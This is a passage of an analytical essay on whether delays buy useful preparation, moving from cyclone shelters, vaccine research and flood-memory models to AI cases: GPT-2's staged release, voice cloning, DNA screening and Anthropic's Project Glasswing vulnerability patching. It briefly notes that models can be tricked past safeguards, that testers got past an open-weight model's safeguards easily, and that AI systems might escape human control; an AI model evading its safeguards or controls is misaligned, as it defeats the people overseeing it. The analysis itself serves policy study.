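Bangladesh shows that a country can prepare without being rich. After the 1970 cyclone, the government and the national Red Crescent Society founded the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, whose volunteers warn coastal villages and help people reach shelter. The death tolls below for the first two storms come from *Increasing the provision of mental health care for vulnerable, disaster-affected people*, and the others come from *A comprehensive review on sustainable coastal zone management in Bangladesh*.

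| Cyclone | Year | Strength | Deaths in Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhola | 1970 | Category 3 | about 300,000 |
| Gorky | 1991 | Category 5 | about 139,000 |
| Sidr | 2007 | similar to Gorky | 3,500 |
| Fani | 2019 | weakened over India first | fewer than 10 |
| Amphan | 2020 | came ashore in India | about 20 |

The programme was 19 years old when Cyclone Gorky killed 139,000 people. Volunteers had spread warnings, but the coast had far too few shelters. The government and foreign donors then built many more, and Cyclone Sidr killed about one-fortieth as many.

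Better preparation explains only part of that fall. The geographer Bimal Kanti Paul compared the two storms in the journal *Natural Hazards* in 2009 and found that Sidr was also less deadly because of how long its surge lasted, and where and when it came ashore. The very low death tolls from Fani and Amphan are even weaker evidence for the shelters, because Bangladesh escaped the worst of both storms. Still, luck alone is unlikely to have cut deaths by a factor of 40. Six months after Sidr, Cyclone Nargis killed well over 100,000 people in neighbouring Myanmar, where the area it struck had few shelters and little experience of severe cyclones.

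Many of the cyclone shelters have another use. *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing* describes 132 buildings from the 1960s that served as council offices and had an upper floor for shelter during storms. Many later shelters are schools, so villagers have a reason to maintain them every year. The volunteers are unpaid, but much of the money for building came from abroad, including a World Bank loan of $375 million approved in 2014.

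Shelters help only those who go to them. Women made up 93 percent of the dead in the 1991 cyclone and almost 83 percent in the 2007 cyclone, according to *Lived-Experience of Women's Well-Being in the Cyclone Shelters of Coastal Bangladesh*. Many women delayed leaving home because they were expected to stay indoors, care for children and keep away from men outside the family.

### Research that carried over to COVID-19 vaccines

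Some of the preparation for COVID-19 was scientific knowledge. A coronavirus enters a cell with its spike protein, which changes shape as the virus fuses with the cell. A vaccine should train the immune system to recognise the earlier shape, but the protein easily flips into the later one. *Domains and Functions of Spike Protein in SARS-Cov-2* explains that scientists studying MERS and HKU1, another human coronavirus, stopped this by replacing two neighbouring amino acids near the point where the spike bends with proline, a stiffer one. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* adds that earlier work on other viruses, including the respiratory virus RSV, had shown the value of holding such proteins in their first shape.

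When Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new virus in January 2020, vaccine designers could make the same change at the matching place. The Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna vaccines both use it.

Research on mRNA had continued between outbreaks because it had other uses. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania reported that chemically altered mRNA provoked much less inflammation, which made it more practical as a medicine. BioNTech then worked mainly on cancer, and Moderna on cancer, heart disease and several viruses, so their investors had no reason to leave when SARS or MERS faded.

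The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March 2020, about nine weeks after the virus's genetic sequence was published. After SARS, the National Institutes of Health had needed about 20 months to get from a sequence to a human trial. Earlier research probably accounts for much of the difference, though money and urgency also helped. Trials took up most of the remaining time before authorisation in December, and they finished quickly partly because so many people were catching the virus.

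The proline change helped but was not essential. AstraZeneca's vaccine lacked it but still prevented most severe illness, though it benefited from the earlier trial of a similar MERS vaccine. There is still no approved vaccine against MERS, which has killed 947 people since 2012, according to *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine*. Like the stalled SARS vaccine in Texas, a MERS vaccine has few customers, but scientists could apply what they had learned from it to another virus.

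### Which features recur?

The table compares these cases with three failures, using five features that might keep preparations going. The entries are rough judgements, and "partly" covers a wide range.

| Case | Legal duty | Money without a yearly vote | Regular rehearsal | Everyday use | Frequent reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea's testing | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Taiwan's masks and command centre | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
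| Dutch flood defences | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Bangladesh's warnings and shelters | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MERS and mRNA research | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| California's reserve | No | No | Unclear | No | No |
| US federal mask reserve | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Canada's outbreak warning network | No | No | Unclear | Yes | No |

Everyday use is the most common factor in lasting preparedness. The best evidence comes from Korea, which had plenty of tests but too few hospital beds, although both were under the same government and followed the same recent outbreak. Laboratories could use their machines and staff for other diseases between emergencies, while an empty isolation bed earns a hospital nothing. But a capacity with many uses can survive and still be unavailable for the emergency it was meant for. Canada's warning network was busy every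 day, and officials still turned it to other work.

A legal duty seems to help most when it requires something an inspector can measure, such as a number of masks or the strength of a dike. US law also requires a stockpile, but it did not require a fixed number of masks in it.

Rehearsal isn't enough. From January to August 2019, the US government ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated a flu pandemic that began in China. It correctly predicted that agencies would argue over who was in charge and that hospitals would struggle to find equipment, but the government did not fix these problems in time. In Korea, by contrast, the laboratory staff who found a gap during their exercise could start filling it themselves.

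These cases give surprisingly little support for relying on money that does not need a yearly vote. Among the successes, only the Dutch water boards clearly have such money, which they raise through their own taxes. Korea's health insurance paid for much of its testing, and private investors paid for some of the mRNA research, but the other successes relied largely on ordinary budgets or donors. Protected money may still help, since none of the failures had it.

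Bangladesh had by far the most reminders, with 70 deadly cyclones since 1797, or about one every three years, according to *Assessing Risks from Cyclones for Human Lives and Livelihoods*. Where disasters are less frequent, governments can create bodies whose job is to keep watch. Witek and Schwartz cite research on Alaska after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, where advisory councils required by the government helped maintain safety measures for two decades. They argue that Canada's agency failed in this role because politicians could overrule it too easily. Y2K engineers did not need such a body because the danger they faced had a fixed date.

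### How much can selected cases prove?

These comparisons are weak evidence about causes, because the successes were selected for having done well. Suppose none of the five features makes a difference, and each is present in 70 percent of all preparedness programmes. The chance that all five successes share a particular feature is then about 17 percent. If the features are independent, the chance that the successes all share at least one of the five is about 60 percent. A pattern like the one for everyday use could therefore easily be a coincidence.

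A better study would start with every country that had suffered a bad outbreak or flood, record the features of its new defences, and check ten years later which defences still worked. It would include countries that passed strict laws and then ignored them, which a study of successes alone could easily miss.

Lasting preparedness also depends on local conditions that laws cannot reproduce. The Netherlands is rich, and a large part of it would flood without dikes, so Dutch voters need little persuading to pay for flood protection. Bangladesh is much poorer, but cyclones strike so often that the volunteers rarely go long without being needed. The same programme might not survive on a coast that floods once a century.

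Rules that make a defence last can also keep a country focused on the danger it remembers while it neglects others. After the 1953 North Sea flood, the Dutch gave priority to sea defences, and work on the river dikes fell behind, partly because residents did not want to lose old houses and familiar landscapes. In early 1995 the rivers rose so high that the authorities evacuated about 250,000 people. The dikes held, and parliament quickly passed a law to speed up work on them.

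## Is a delay worth having if attention fades during it?

A delay can make a disaster smaller if people prepare during it, or larger if they lose interest while more people and property move into danger. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, making the usual case for delay, which is that postponing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "gives society more time to prepare". Hydrologists have modelled how towns behave in the quiet years between floods, and a simpler version of their models shows when extra time helps.

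### Memory in flood models

Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, simulated an imaginary town called WetTown over 2,000 years. The town trades along the river, so it grows fastest, by up to 2 percent a year, when it is close to the water. After a flood, residents build further away and raise the levees if they can afford to. Their memory of floods, M, follows this equation:

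dM/dt = Δ(t) × shock − μM

Δ(t) is zero except at the moment of a flood, when memory jumps by the size of the shock. The shock equals the share of the town that the flood destroys, or half of that if residents then raise the levees, because the new levees reassure them. A flood that destroys 40 percent of the town adds 0.4 to M, or 0.2 if residents raise the levees. Between floods only the last term matters, so memory shrinks by the same proportion every year. Di Baldassarre and colleagues set μ at 0.05 a year, so memory halves in about 15 years.

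Their main result is that a town with affordable levees exchanges frequent small floods for rare catastrophic ones. The levees keep out the small floods that would have reminded residents of the danger, so the town moves closer to the river. Levees also confine the water and make it rise higher, which adds to the damage when it comes over the top.

The levees could still be good for the town if they lasted long enough. The town with the cheapest levees grew the most when levees lost only about 5 percent of their height in 200 years, even though its rare floods were more destructive. When they lost about half, it grew less than towns that had to pay more for levees.

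Viglione, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2014), in *Insights from socio-hydrology modelling on dealing with flood risk*, used the same memory equation and simulated each type of town under 1,000 random flood histories. Floods wiped out towns that forgot quickly, trusted their levees too much and liked taking risks. But towns that never forgot and distrusted their levees moved so far from the river that their economies collapsed.

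Luck also mattered, since some towns with identical traits grew or died out depending on the order in which the floods came. Residents could forget the danger during a long quiet spell early on and settle too close to the water.

Neither model can forecast what a real town will do. Di Baldassarre and colleagues call theirs an "educated hypothesis" about how people and floods affect each other.

### How fast do people really forget?

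Barendrecht, Viglione and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Empirical Data for Estimating the Parameters*, fitted a similar model to about 200 years of records from Dresden, on the river Elbe. They estimated that awareness of floods halved every 17 years and household preparations every 34.5 years. Earlier estimates for awareness were 7 to 10 years. The Dresden figures are uncertain because the surveys of awareness began only in 2002. Barendrecht and colleagues also required preparations to fade more slowly than awareness in the model, so the data did not establish that they do.

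By 2002 Dresden had gone more than 50 years without a damaging flood, and in the model both awareness and preparation had fallen almost to zero. After the flood that year, households took precautions such as buying water barriers. The modelled loss fell from €166 million in 2002 to €112 million in the next severe flood, in 2013. The river also peaked lower in 2013, so preparation explains only part of the improvement.

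Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, looked at where people founded 1,293 Czech settlements over nine centuries that included seven extreme floods. In the 25 years after a flood, people built new settlements higher above the water, but the next generation built at roughly the old height again. Forgetting is one explanation, but Fanta and colleagues acknowledge that people may have remembered the floods and decided that living near water was worth the risk.

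### A worked example

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from any of these papers. Suppose a scare happens today and a government can postpone the harm by T years. Attention to the danger, or salience, starts at S0 and then fades as memory does between floods:

S(t) = S0 × exp(−μt)

Attention halves every two years, which makes μ about 0.35, a faster decay than in the flood estimates. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* describes collective memory as a slow variable, but budgets can collapse within a year or two of a scare.

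The government spends on defences in proportion to attention, at a rate of aS. Defences, K, start at zero and wear out as masks expire and trained staff leave:

dK/dt = aS − δK

If defences halve every seven years without new spending, δ is about 0.10. Solving the equation gives the level of defences at any time:

K(t) = aS0/(μ − δ) × (exp(−δt) − exp(−μt))

The unit for defences, K, is one year's spending at the initial panic rate, aS0. Defences peak at 1.75 units after about 5.1 years, when new spending only just replaces what wears out. By year 10 they have fallen to 1.37 units, although the government has spent 2.8 units in total.

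Meanwhile, the number of people and the amount of property exposed to the danger grow at a rate g of 0.10 a year, doubling about every seven years. The harm when the delay ends is:

harm = exp(gT − 0.5K)

Each unit of K cuts the harm by about 39 percent. With no delay, T and K are both zero and the harm is 1. After a five-year delay it is exp(0.5 − 0.87), or about 0.69, so the delay has reduced the harm by nearly a third. After ten years it is exp(1 − 0.69), or about 1.37, which is worse than if the harm had come at once. (This figure matches the level of defences in year 10 only by coincidence.)

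The harm is lowest, at 0.61, if the delay ends after about three years. Defences are still improving then, but exposure has started to grow faster than they can offset. If the delay ends just before year eight, the harm is back to 1.

### Fading attention and growing exposure

Fading attention alone can't push the harm above 1 in this example. If exposure did not grow, a ten-year delay would cut the harm to 0.50. After a much longer delay, the defences would wear out almost completely and the harm would return to 1. People would have wasted much of the delay but still gained years without the harm.

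A delay makes the eventual harm larger only when exposure grows faster than defences. Even then, a ten-year delay may be worthwhile, because people who would have suffered today get ten more safe years. An economist who discounts future losses by 3.2 percent a year would consider a harm today about as bad as one 37 percent larger in ten years. At a higher discount rate, the delay looks worthwhile. Many philosophers object to counting a death as less bad just because it happens later, so they would give the extra harm more weight.

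A standing budget can keep defences from falling so far behind. Suppose the government also spends at a fifth of the initial panic rate every year, however calm people feel. Defences in year 10 are then 2.64 instead of 1.37, and the harm falls from 1.37 to about 0.72.

Much of this improvement comes from spending more money. If the government spread only the original 2.8 years' worth of spending evenly over the decade, the harm after ten years would be 1.12. Spreading the money evenly would also leave the country less protected early on, with a harm of 0.95 after five years instead of 0.69. A burst of panic spending is therefore useful if the delay might end soon, and a standing budget works best when added to it.

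A fixed standing budget also cannot keep up forever with exposure that doubles every seven years. In this example the harm passes 1 again after nearly 13 years. To keep it below 1 for longer, the government would have to keep raising the budget, slow the growth in exposure or find cheaper defences.

### Changing one assumption

Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were. The harm without a delay is always 1.

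| Change | Harm after 5 years | Harm after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| Exposure does not grow | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Exposure grows at 0.02 a year | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Exposure grows at 0.20 a year | 1.13 | 3.72 |
| Attention halves every year | 1.01 | 1.99 |
| Attention halves every 4 years | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Defences halve every 14 years | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| Defences are half as effective | 1.07 | 1.93 |
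| Standing budget of a fifth of the panic rate | 0.46 | 0.72 |

Whether a delay is worth having depends heavily on how fast exposure grows, and the assumed rate is much too high for houses on a flood plain. WetTown grew by at most 2 percent a year. In the Dresden model, the built-up share of the flood plain took more than two centuries to double, from 18 percent in 1798 to 37 percent in 2014. At 2 percent a year, even a ten-year delay with fading attention cuts the harm by well over a third. A rate of 10 percent or more is more plausible for a new technology that spreads quickly, or where the delay itself draws people into danger, as levees can.

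The example also assumes that exposure grows at the same rate however worried people are. This is fairly realistic for Dresden, where Barendrecht and colleagues found that awareness had almost no influence on building in the flood plain. It would be wrong for a town like WetTown, whose residents move away from the river after a flood.

In practice, countries' protection has sometimes caught up with their growing exposure. *Global-scale river flood vulnerability in the last 50 years* compared reported flood losses with estimates of what lay in the water's path. In every income group except the richest countries, vulnerability first rose and then fell, possibly because wealth on flood plains at first grew faster than protection, which later improved. But the early records list few floods, especially in poor countries, so some of the initial rise may come from better reporting.

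### What the example leaves out

People can learn during a delay, so that the same money buys better protection. If defences became 5 percent more effective each year, the harm after ten years would be 0.89 instead of 1.37. This could make a long delay worth having even if attention and budgets faded just as quickly. But the learning may stop if researchers lose their funding too, as happened after SARS.

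Some defences can last after fear fades. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) compares two models of how communities respond to flood warnings. In the first, only memory keeps people prepared, and preparation falls to zero during a long period without floods. In the second, people also trust the warning system, and they can stay prepared after they have forgotten past floods. An unpredicted flood revives the memory of floods but makes people trust the warnings less.

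The Dutch water boards raise their own taxes, so they are another defence that does not depend on voters being frightened. Paprotny, Tilloy and colleagues (2025) report in *Attribution of flood impacts shows strong benefits of adaptation in Europe* that adaptation has done a lot to limit flood damage across Europe since 1950. This is hard to reconcile with a model in which all protection wears out soon after a scare.

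The harm may also never arrive, because during the delay someone might find a cure or the danger might turn out to be smaller than experts feared. If there were a 27 percent chance of either happening within ten years, the expected harm after a ten-year delay would be 1.37 × 0.73, or about 1, the same as with no delay. A higher chance would mean that the delay reduced the expected harm, even though exposure had outgrown defences.

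Finally, the example ignores the harm that waiting can do. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The longer people wait, the more of them die of things the technology might have prevented. Bostrom's models allow for progress on safety during a delay, yet they suggest that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But he judges the timing by what is good for people who already exist. Someone who also cares about future generations would have more reason to wait, if the delay made a catastrophe less likely.

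## How has the time bought by restricting AI capabilities been used?

AI companies have several times held back a system so that others could prepare for its effects, with uneven results. OpenAI's delay of a text generator in 2019 produced useful research but few lasting defences. Some banks went on accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity long after software could imitate it. The United States wrote rules for screening DNA orders, then set out to replace them before they were well established. Since April 2026, programmers have patched hundreds of the software flaws found by Anthropic's models, but thousands of reports are still pending.

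### The case for adapting during a delay

Restrictions on an AI capability tend to weaken over time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that training the 2020 language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. People can also steal a model, trick it into ignoring its safeguards, or strip the safeguards from a copy they have downloaded.

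Bernardi and colleagues therefore want societies to adapt as well, by reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving him access to secret files. The company could make the attack harder to attempt by hiding staff contact details, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It could also train staff to spot such emails and let very few people open the most sensitive files, which is defence. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted among the real ones would make the theft less useful, which is remedy.

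Adaptation also lets people keep more of a technology's benefits. A model that refuses all questions about virology may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and scientists. Bernardi and colleagues want to keep safeguards but stop relying on them alone.

Helen Toner's version of the argument puts more weight on timing. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she agrees that AI may soon help people hack power grids or make biological weapons, but doubts that governments could keep such abilities out of the wrong hands for long. She writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government trying to control a fixed level of capability would have to watch more and more people and would still fail.

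Toner would treat the time before a capability spreads as an adaptation buffer and use it to build defences. Developers can extend that time by delaying wide release, or researchers can forecast the capability earlier so that the work starts sooner. In 2025 she thought this early forecasting had already happened for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were on the cusp of doing so.

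Toner does not claim that this will be enough. Several dangers could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes widely available models much better at hacking. She is also less hopeful that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control. Some of the defences she suggests, such as a universal flu vaccine, would probably take many years, and for those an early forecast helps much more than delaying a release by a few months.

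### How long the buffer lasts

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer can't monitor how people use it or take it back. The best closed models can be used only through their developers, and the time open-weight models take to match them is a rough measure of how much time restricting access provides. *Open-weight models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, put the average lag at four months in May 2026, based on an index that combines many tests of general ability. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months.

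The lag seems to be somewhat longer for hacking, but it has shrunk. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimated it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. GLM-5.2's safeguards did little to slow the testers.

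Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If those lags held, an open-weight model would match it between August and November. AISI warned against such projections because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. A later British and American test supports the warning. According to The Decoder, the open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking.

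The delay gained by restricting a model can also end early if another company releases a similar one. AISI counted OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.5 as available to customers from 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic announced it was holding Mythos Preview back. The GPT-5.5 release was much less risky than an open-weight release because OpenAI could still monitor its customers, but Anthropic did not control how long the delay would last.

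These periods are short compared with the time people take to forget. If attention halves every two years, as in the worked example of delay and fading attention, it falls by 11 percent in four months and 18 percent in seven. During a single buffer of this length, people are more likely to fail to build defences fast enough than to forget the danger.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. The company published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model, which was about twelve times as large, to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. OpenAI wanted researchers to use that time to study misuse and detection, and developers to use it to discuss how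 to publish such models.

OpenAI used the delay to work with four research institutions, including a Cornell University team that tested how credible people found the model's writing. It also published a detector that recognised the full model's output about 95 percent of the time, but said this was not accurate enough to rely on alone. The delay effectively ended early, in August, when two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000 worth of computing.

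By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and many researchers thought the company had exaggerated the danger. The lack of such evidence before the full release could not show whether they were right, just as the lack of major computer failures in January 2000 could not show whether the Y2K warnings were exaggerated. The full release was a fair test because anyone could then use the complete model. Nobody could trace a wave of machine-written propaganda to GPT-2 afterward, so that model probably posed little danger.

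The defences did not last until stronger models arrived. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and a new detector two months later. The detector recognised only 26 percent of AI-written text, and OpenAI withdrew it that summer. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and lifted the ban four months later, which suggests they had no plan for homework that a machine could write. Schools had had almost four years since the first public warning, but few teachers would have heard of GPT-2, and nobody in 2019 knew how quickly the technology would improve. The most durable result was probably staged release, which Bernardi and colleagues list among the standard ways to limit a risky model.

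### Voice cloning and banks

In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second sample, and said it was not yet releasing the model widely. OpenAI urged banks to phase out voice authentication, which some of them use to identify customers over the phone by comparing a set spoken phrase with a stored recording. It also called for laws to protect people's voices, public education about fake audio, and better ways to trace where a recording came from.

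OpenAI's restraint bought very little time because other companies already sold voice cloning. The start-up ElevenLabs had opened its tool to the public in January 2023, and within weeks the journalist Joseph Cox used it to get past the voice check on his own account at Lloyds Bank. In 2024, OpenAI mostly gave banks another warning about a danger they already faced.

Some banks did not act on the warning. In November 2024 a BBC reporter got past the voice checks at two British banks, Santander and Halifax, with a clone of her own voice. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference at the US Federal Reserve that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint before moving large sums. He called this "a crazy thing to still be doing". It is unclear how many have stopped since.

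Some people think banks should keep using voice checks. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, suggested in April 2025 that banks use more voice analysis, together with other checks, to catch deepfakes. Banks say that voice is only one of several things they check, and a reporter who calls from her own phone about her own account can get past those checks more easily than a stranger could.

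Lack of capacity is a weak excuse for banks, which already have passcodes and phone apps that could replace a voice check, and large security departments. But a bank usually bears at least part of the cost when a thief empties an account, so it has some reason to drop a check that loses it money. Keeping the check for a while may have been a commercial decision, unless losses from cloned voices have been large, which outsiders can't easily find out. It looks more like complacency if the bank never tested its system against a cloned voice.

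### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus may need to order pieces of its DNA from a company. Many large suppliers have voluntarily compared orders with lists of dangerous sequences since 2009, but a buyer can go to a firm that does not. The checks can also miss dangerous orders. In a 2023 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

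Toner suggests screening as one use for an adaptation buffer. In 2025 developers began applying stricter biological safeguards. Anthropic did so in May with Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a weapon. OpenAI followed in July with its ChatGPT agent. These measures made it harder to get dangerous advice from those companies' models but did not apply to DNA suppliers.

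American rules were less advanced six months after the safeguards began than before. President Biden ordered officials in October 2023 to set standards for screening, and they published them the following April. From spring 2025, federally funded scientists were to buy only from suppliers that followed the standards. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and in May told officials to revise or replace the standards within 90 days. The deadline passed in August without a new version.

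The new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a stricter screening requirement, with enforcement instead of suppliers' own assurances. In December the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the EU, and early in 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill for the United States. These were only proposals, and at the end of 2025 no federal law required American suppliers to screen orders.

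During this delay, replacing a predecessor's policy took priority over having one in force. A lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation, since the screening software existed, most of the large firms already used it, and officials had a finished set of standards. Officials do not seem to have forgotten the issue either, since the White House kept saying that screening mattered. The lack of any visible attack may have made the gap in policy easier to tolerate, but the dates alone cannot show that.

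Scientists and DNA suppliers did better without waiting for a law. In 2023, a team led by Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software no longer recognised the DNA that encoded them. The team told the suppliers privately and helped them improve the software before publishing the problem in *Science* in October 2025. The improved software caught about 97 percent of the redesigned sequences that were most likely to work.

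### What Project Glasswing set out to do

Project Glasswing is the most ambitious and best-documented attempt so far to use a restricted AI model for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

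Anthropic did not release the model to the public but gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their systems before criminals or other companies had a similar model. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software.

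Anthropic loosened the restriction in steps. By late May, it intended to release Mythos "in the coming weeks", according to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*. It had said it would first need much stronger safeguards. In June, Project Glasswing expanded beyond its original partners, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026). In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that business customers could use the model's successor through a security product. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, with fewer blocks than ordinary customers face.

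### Flaws found, reported and patched

Anthropic and its partners together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Partners mostly repair their own products and have not published full counts. Mozilla said it found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

The public numbers are better for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Its dashboard has changed since the spring, so the May figures come from the copy that Coopersmith (2026) sent to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from the dashboard itself. The last row is the difference between the two rows above it.

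| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers, the programmers who look after each project, patched about 23 flaws a week between the two dates, while the number of reports grew by about 149 a week. The backlog therefore roughly tripled. People also have to install a patch before it protects them, and the dashboard does not measure how many do.

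In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and most of that time remained. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed some fixes. And the people who fix software already had more work than they could handle.

By November the 90-day limit could no longer explain much, because it had passed in August for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 early reports, about 60 percent of the reports would still have had no known patch after more than five months. But some of the reports were wrong and needed no patch. No outside expert had checked 1,129 of the early ones, which Anthropic had sent directly to maintainers at their request.

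### Doubts about the count

Early on, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Some of the secrecy is justified, because describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Anthropic publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding in a public ledger so that outsiders can later check that the company has not changed the description, but the fingerprint does not show that the finding was right or important.

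Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings are real is less impressive than it sounds, because the count includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Six outside security firms reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009. Reviewers also downgraded many findings that Mythos Preview had rated as serious. Of the 1,752 such flaws in open-source software that people had checked by May, 1,094 were both real and serious.

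Reports that skip the review can be much worse. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had looked at, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and he had not yet decided on the other nine, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Curl is only one project, and experts had already examined it closely, so other maintainers may get more useful reports.

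The number of patches is also in dispute. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, against 629 on the dashboard. According to VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, the ledger gained only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November, while the dashboard's total rose by 208 from the 421 it showed in September.

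Nobody has publicly reconciled the two counts. The lower one is probably too low. VulnCheck itself has traced 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, and maintainers often publish an entry and a patch together, though an entry does not prove that a patch exists. The higher count comes from a company that wants the project to look successful. On either count, most reported flaws have no known patch.

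VulnCheck adds that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic overstated the danger. The low number is some evidence that the typical flaw is not very useful to criminals. But the number would also be low if the project had succeeded, since it was supposed to find flaws before attackers did, and few attackers had a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

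### Is the slow patching a sign of complacency?

Much of the delay occurs before a maintainer hears about a flaw. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of the reviewed findings. Some of the rest were already known or not worth fixing, and the others were waiting because Anthropic and the firms had too few people to write them up. About 28,000 possible flaws had gone to neither a firm for review nor a maintainer.

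Anthropic tried to get around this problem in October with a free scanning tool that maintainers can run when they choose. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the tool also proposes fixes. This should help maintainers whose main problem is writing fixes. It may add work for someone in Stenberg's position, who has to find out which reports are wrong.

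Maintainers do not seem to be ignoring the reports, since they had replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 by November. In May several said they were badly short of time, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly so they could design patches properly. They were also dealing with many poor reports that other people had generated with AI. Many maintainers are volunteers who work on their projects in the evenings.

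Companies have patched their own code much faster than the open-source projects have. Anthropic said in May that business customers had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. That is about 700 a week, compared with about 23 for the open-source projects. Anthropic did not report how serious those flaws were, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that having paid staff who can change their own code matters more than having the strongest model.

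The low patch rate is mostly a problem of capacity. Machines can find flaws faster than volunteers can repair them, so it would be unfair to call the volunteers complacent. The patch count also leaves out defences that work even when a flaw remains open, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login or keeping good records of who entered a network. Anthropic recommended both, but there are no comparable figures for how many organisations took the advice.

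The shortage of maintainers is partly due to older neglect. In 2014 researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that protected much of the world's web traffic. The project had been getting about $2,000 a year in donations. After this warning, technology companies pledged several million dollars to support such work, but twelve years later many projects that large firms depend on still have one or two unpaid maintainers.

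Anthropic's own spending went mainly to finding flaws. Its original offer of model credits was up to 25 times as large as its donations to open-source organisations. In August it added a $35 million fund, which TNW (2026) says is meant for patching and for designs that rule out whole classes of attack. This fund also consists of credits, which can help a maintainer write a patch but can't replace her wages if she takes a month off work to check it.

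## Could AI safeguards that keep harm out of sight weaken the case for public defences?

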